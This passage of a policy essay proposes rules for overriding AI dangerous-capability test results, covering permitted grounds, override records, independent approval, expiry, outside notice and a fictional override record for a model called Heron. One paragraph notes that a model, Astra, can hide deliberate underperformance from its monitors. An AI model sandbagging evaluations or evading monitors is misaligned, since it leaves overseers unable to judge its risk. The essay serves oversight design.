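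The sales forecasts provide the best argument against a size limit, because large changes to them were right more often than small ones. A saturated test may also be badly wrong. These are good reasons to allow large departures from test results when there is new evidence, but not to let a committee make them on its own authority. The forecasters' errors also did much less harm than wrongly clearing a dangerous model could.

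### Listed grounds

A list of permitted grounds would exclude reasons that have nothing to do with danger, such as a launch date or a competitor's release. For a downward override, a developer might accept four:

- Staff ran the test incorrectly.
- The model had probably seen the answers during training.
- Older models known to be harmless also pass the test.
- A test closer to the real threat gives a different answer.

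Only the last ground gives much reason to think the model is safe. The others just show that the score means little. If the committee ignored Heron's score on the questions, the chance of danger would return from 35% to the original 10%, still five times the 2% limit. A committee that discredits a test therefore needs another one before it can clear the model.

A list of permitted grounds for an override can also contain a mistake, as the federal probation system's sex-offence policy did. An AI developer could make the same kind of mistake by listing "the model lacks hands-on laboratory skill" without checking whether attackers need the model to have that skill. The developer should therefore require evidence for each ground when it writes the list, and remove any ground that later tests contradict. A committee with a good reason that nobody anticipated could still take it to the board.

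Upward overrides don't need such a list, because a plausible concern is enough. Low scores are especially suspect when a model, like Astra, can hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors. For models that underperform on purpose, OpenAI suggests in its framework either finding a way to draw out their full ability or using "a conservative upper bound" on what they would have scored. A developer that wrote that adjustment into its rules could reach the cautious answer without an override.

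### A written record before release

The committee should finish its record before anyone decides to release the model. People who write their reasons afterwards know which decision they need to defend and may not remember how uncertain they were.

OpenAI already promises to document why it considers a model's risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. An override record should include the same kind of conditions and state what the original rule would have required. Without the original requirement, a later reader may not realise that the company overrode anything.

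A company might object that lawyers will edit everything useful out of any such record because a court could obtain it. Short factual fields make this harder. A lawyer can soften a paragraph about "residual uncertainty", but cannot change a score of 2.4 or a confidence of 90% without falsifying the record. The objection that the record would delay a release is weaker, since one page should not hold up a release that has taken months to prepare. OpenAI published its first finding on Astra within a day, and its framework has a fast-track procedure for urgent cases.

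Staff should add corrections to the record without deleting the original entries. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in the GPT-6 Astra system card, which lists dated changes. In an entry for September 22, for example, the company explains that it had updated some alignment tests and added the new results in an appendix. If a committee later changed its reason for clearing a model, a dated addition would let readers compare the two reasons.

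A record is also useful only if someone reads it. An internal audit team could examine a yearly sample of all determinations, including those not labelled as overrides, which might reveal downward overrides that staff had described as interpretations. Anthropic already promises regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, so it could add this check without creating a new institution.

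### Approval and dissent

For a downward override, the approver should have nothing to gain from the launch. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers offer a usable definition: a reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and its example of a bad choice is a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on work for AI companies.

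Few employees would meet that standard. OpenAI appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time, and its leadership can reappoint them, so a member who opposes a launch depends on the same leaders for another term. Leaders can also reorganise the teams that provide the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if it does, the approver still needs to know who could dissolve it.

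The serious objections to an independent approver are that someone independent enough may not understand the evidence, and that approval can become routine, as it apparently did for the federal probation supervisors. The approver could check only whether the record contains new evidence and whether that evidence supports the required confidence, rather than repeat the committee's work. The approver would need the power to refuse, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. For most thresholds, a refusal would leave the safeguards in place without cancelling the model, so it would not paralyse the company. If the approver never refused in several years, the board should check whether the committee was unusually careful or the approver was careless.

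Overrides that raise a model's risk class should be easier to approve than those that lower it. For example, either of Anthropic's two decision-makers could be allowed to raise the class alone, while lowering it would require both of them and the independent approver.

Before discussing an override, committee members should also write down how likely they think it is to be right. Suppose five members give 99%, 99%, 98%, 97% and 70%. Three meet the required 98% and a fourth is close, but the average is only 93%. The member who said 70% may have misunderstood the test, or may be the only one who knows about a particular laboratory technique. The committee should find out which before it proceeds. Exact percentages also avoid the problem of the wide answer range in Anthropic's staff survey.

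Dissenters may still keep quiet if they fear for their jobs, and in a committee of five, colleagues can often guess who wrote an anonymous answer. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly, which helps people who speak out but doesn't make dissent comfortable. Collecting the numbers before the discussion reduces the pressure somewhat, because nobody yet knows which view will be unpopular. The approver should receive all the numbers and the full text of any written objection.

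### Expiry and retesting

A downward override should expire on a fixed date. If nobody has retested the model by then, it should return to the class indicated by its original test result. Anyone who wants to keep the exception then has to get the model retested, whereas an indefinite override can stay in place simply because everyone has forgotten about it.

OpenAI comes fairly close to this by deciding every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. But it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Both exceptions would be too generous for an override, because people may find better ways to use an unchanged model, and releasing a stronger model doesn't make the old one safer. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must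 discuss whether some earlier decisions to use models internally still look reasonable given new information. It could extend that review to every downward override.

Companies could test old and new models together, which would also show whether the test had become saturated. This could address the objection they may raise that, with such frequent releases, retesting old models wastes scarce experts' time. Few retests would be needed if downward overrides were as rare as the 98% standard implies.

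Precautionary classifications need a review date too, but they should not lapse automatically. The company can remove the restrictions if the review produces strong evidence that the model is safe, but should keep them if there is no new evidence.

### Notice to outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can object to an override only if they know about it. Axios quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra's release. This is a useful precedent, but a company has more reason to volunteer that it is being cautious than that it has cleared a model despite a test result, so a rule requiring disclosure matters most in the second case.

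Anthropic's procedure for outside review is the most detailed of any developer's, but it would be too slow for an override. Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their public comments within 30 days. If Heron's developer had followed that timetable after clearing the model on February 12, the reviewers might not have commented until March 21, almost three weeks after the planned release. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board's own. For a downward override, a developer could send reviewers the one-page record immediately and delay the release until at least one had replied.

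The main objection to notices of overrides is that the evidence may be dangerous or commercially valuable. A notice could leave out the test questions and still give the score, the rule and the reason for departing from it. Anthropic already plans to reveal the existence of every redaction in its public Risk Reports, and a developer could do the same in its notices. The reviewers would not have a veto, though Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies might review such arguments voluntarily until governments create something stronger.

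### No redefinition while a model is pending

A company can avoid all these rules by changing the threshold. It should therefore judge each model by the thresholds and tests in force when it began testing that model. The company can change the threshold for future models if it later concludes that the threshold was wrong. To clear the pending model, it would have to override the test result openly, with a record and independent approval.

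The best argument against this rule is that a company often discovers a threshold's faults only when a model gets close to it. OpenAI faced this problem with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework as models approached or reached its Critical thresholds. OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for that level, so it could not simply have frozen its rules until it released Astra.

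The ban should therefore cover only changes that make the pending model easier to clear or that weaken its required safeguards. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have added a missing standard or tightened an existing one. OpenAI did not use the rewrite to avoid classifying Astra as Critical.

The ban wouldn't be permanent, even though companies almost always have a model in testing, because the old rule would apply only to models already in testing and the new one could apply to the next model at once. The company would have to record when each model's testing began. Otherwise, it could rename a model already in testing and apply the new rule to it. Anthropic already says it will try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, and it could make the same promise about thresholds that a model is about to cross.

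### A one-page override record

The fictional record below applies these rules to a model called Heron. The committee wants to clear Heron because it thinks the laboratory task was too easy.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Heron, final version. Testing began January 4, 2027. Proposed determination February 12, planned release March 1. |
| Rule when testing began | Over the threshold if volunteers with Heron's help succeed at least twice as often as those without it. |
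| Result | 12 of 40 with help and 5 of 40 without, a ratio of 2.4. |
| Determination under the rule | Over the threshold. |
| Proposed override | Downward. The result is above the cut-off, so the committee needs substantial new evidence and the board's approval. |
| Reason | Growing the harmless organism is easier than growing a dangerous one. |
| New evidence | A written comparison by two biologists. No new test. |
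| Evidence against | Heron scored 74% on the written questions. It also diagnosed a contaminated culture from a photograph, which neither test covered. |
| Costs | The company estimated in December that wrongly clearing a model would cost 50 times as much as a needless restriction. |
| Confidence required | 98%. |
| Confidence before discussion | 97%, 95%, 95%, 90% and 60%. Average 87%. |
| Dissent | One member thinks that Heron's advice on failed cultures would also help with a dangerous organism. |
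| Independent approver | A board member with no shares in the company, acting for the board. |
| Decision | Refused on February 15. Heron counts as over the threshold and keeps its safeguards. |
| Retest | A harder task with 400 volunteers by June 30, under staff who did not sit on the committee. |
| Expiry | June 30, if the approver had agreed. |
| Notice | Outside reviewers received this page on February 15. |

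The company recorded its cost estimate in December, before it had a result. If it had waited until February, the committee could have lowered the required confidence to 91% by deciding that a wrongly cleared model would cost only ten times as much as a needless restriction. That still would not have been enough here, because the average was 87%.

The committee also learns from the refusal how much more evidence it needs. Its members put the chance that Heron is dangerous at about 13% on average. To get below 2%, they would need a result about seven times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. The biologists could help design a task that might produce such a result, but the 13% already takes into account their opinion of the old task.

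If Heron had scored 1.4 and the committee wanted to class it as dangerous, the record could be much shorter, with only the date, the rule, the result, the concern and a review date. The safeguards would be justified if even one member reasonably believed there was a 5% chance of danger.
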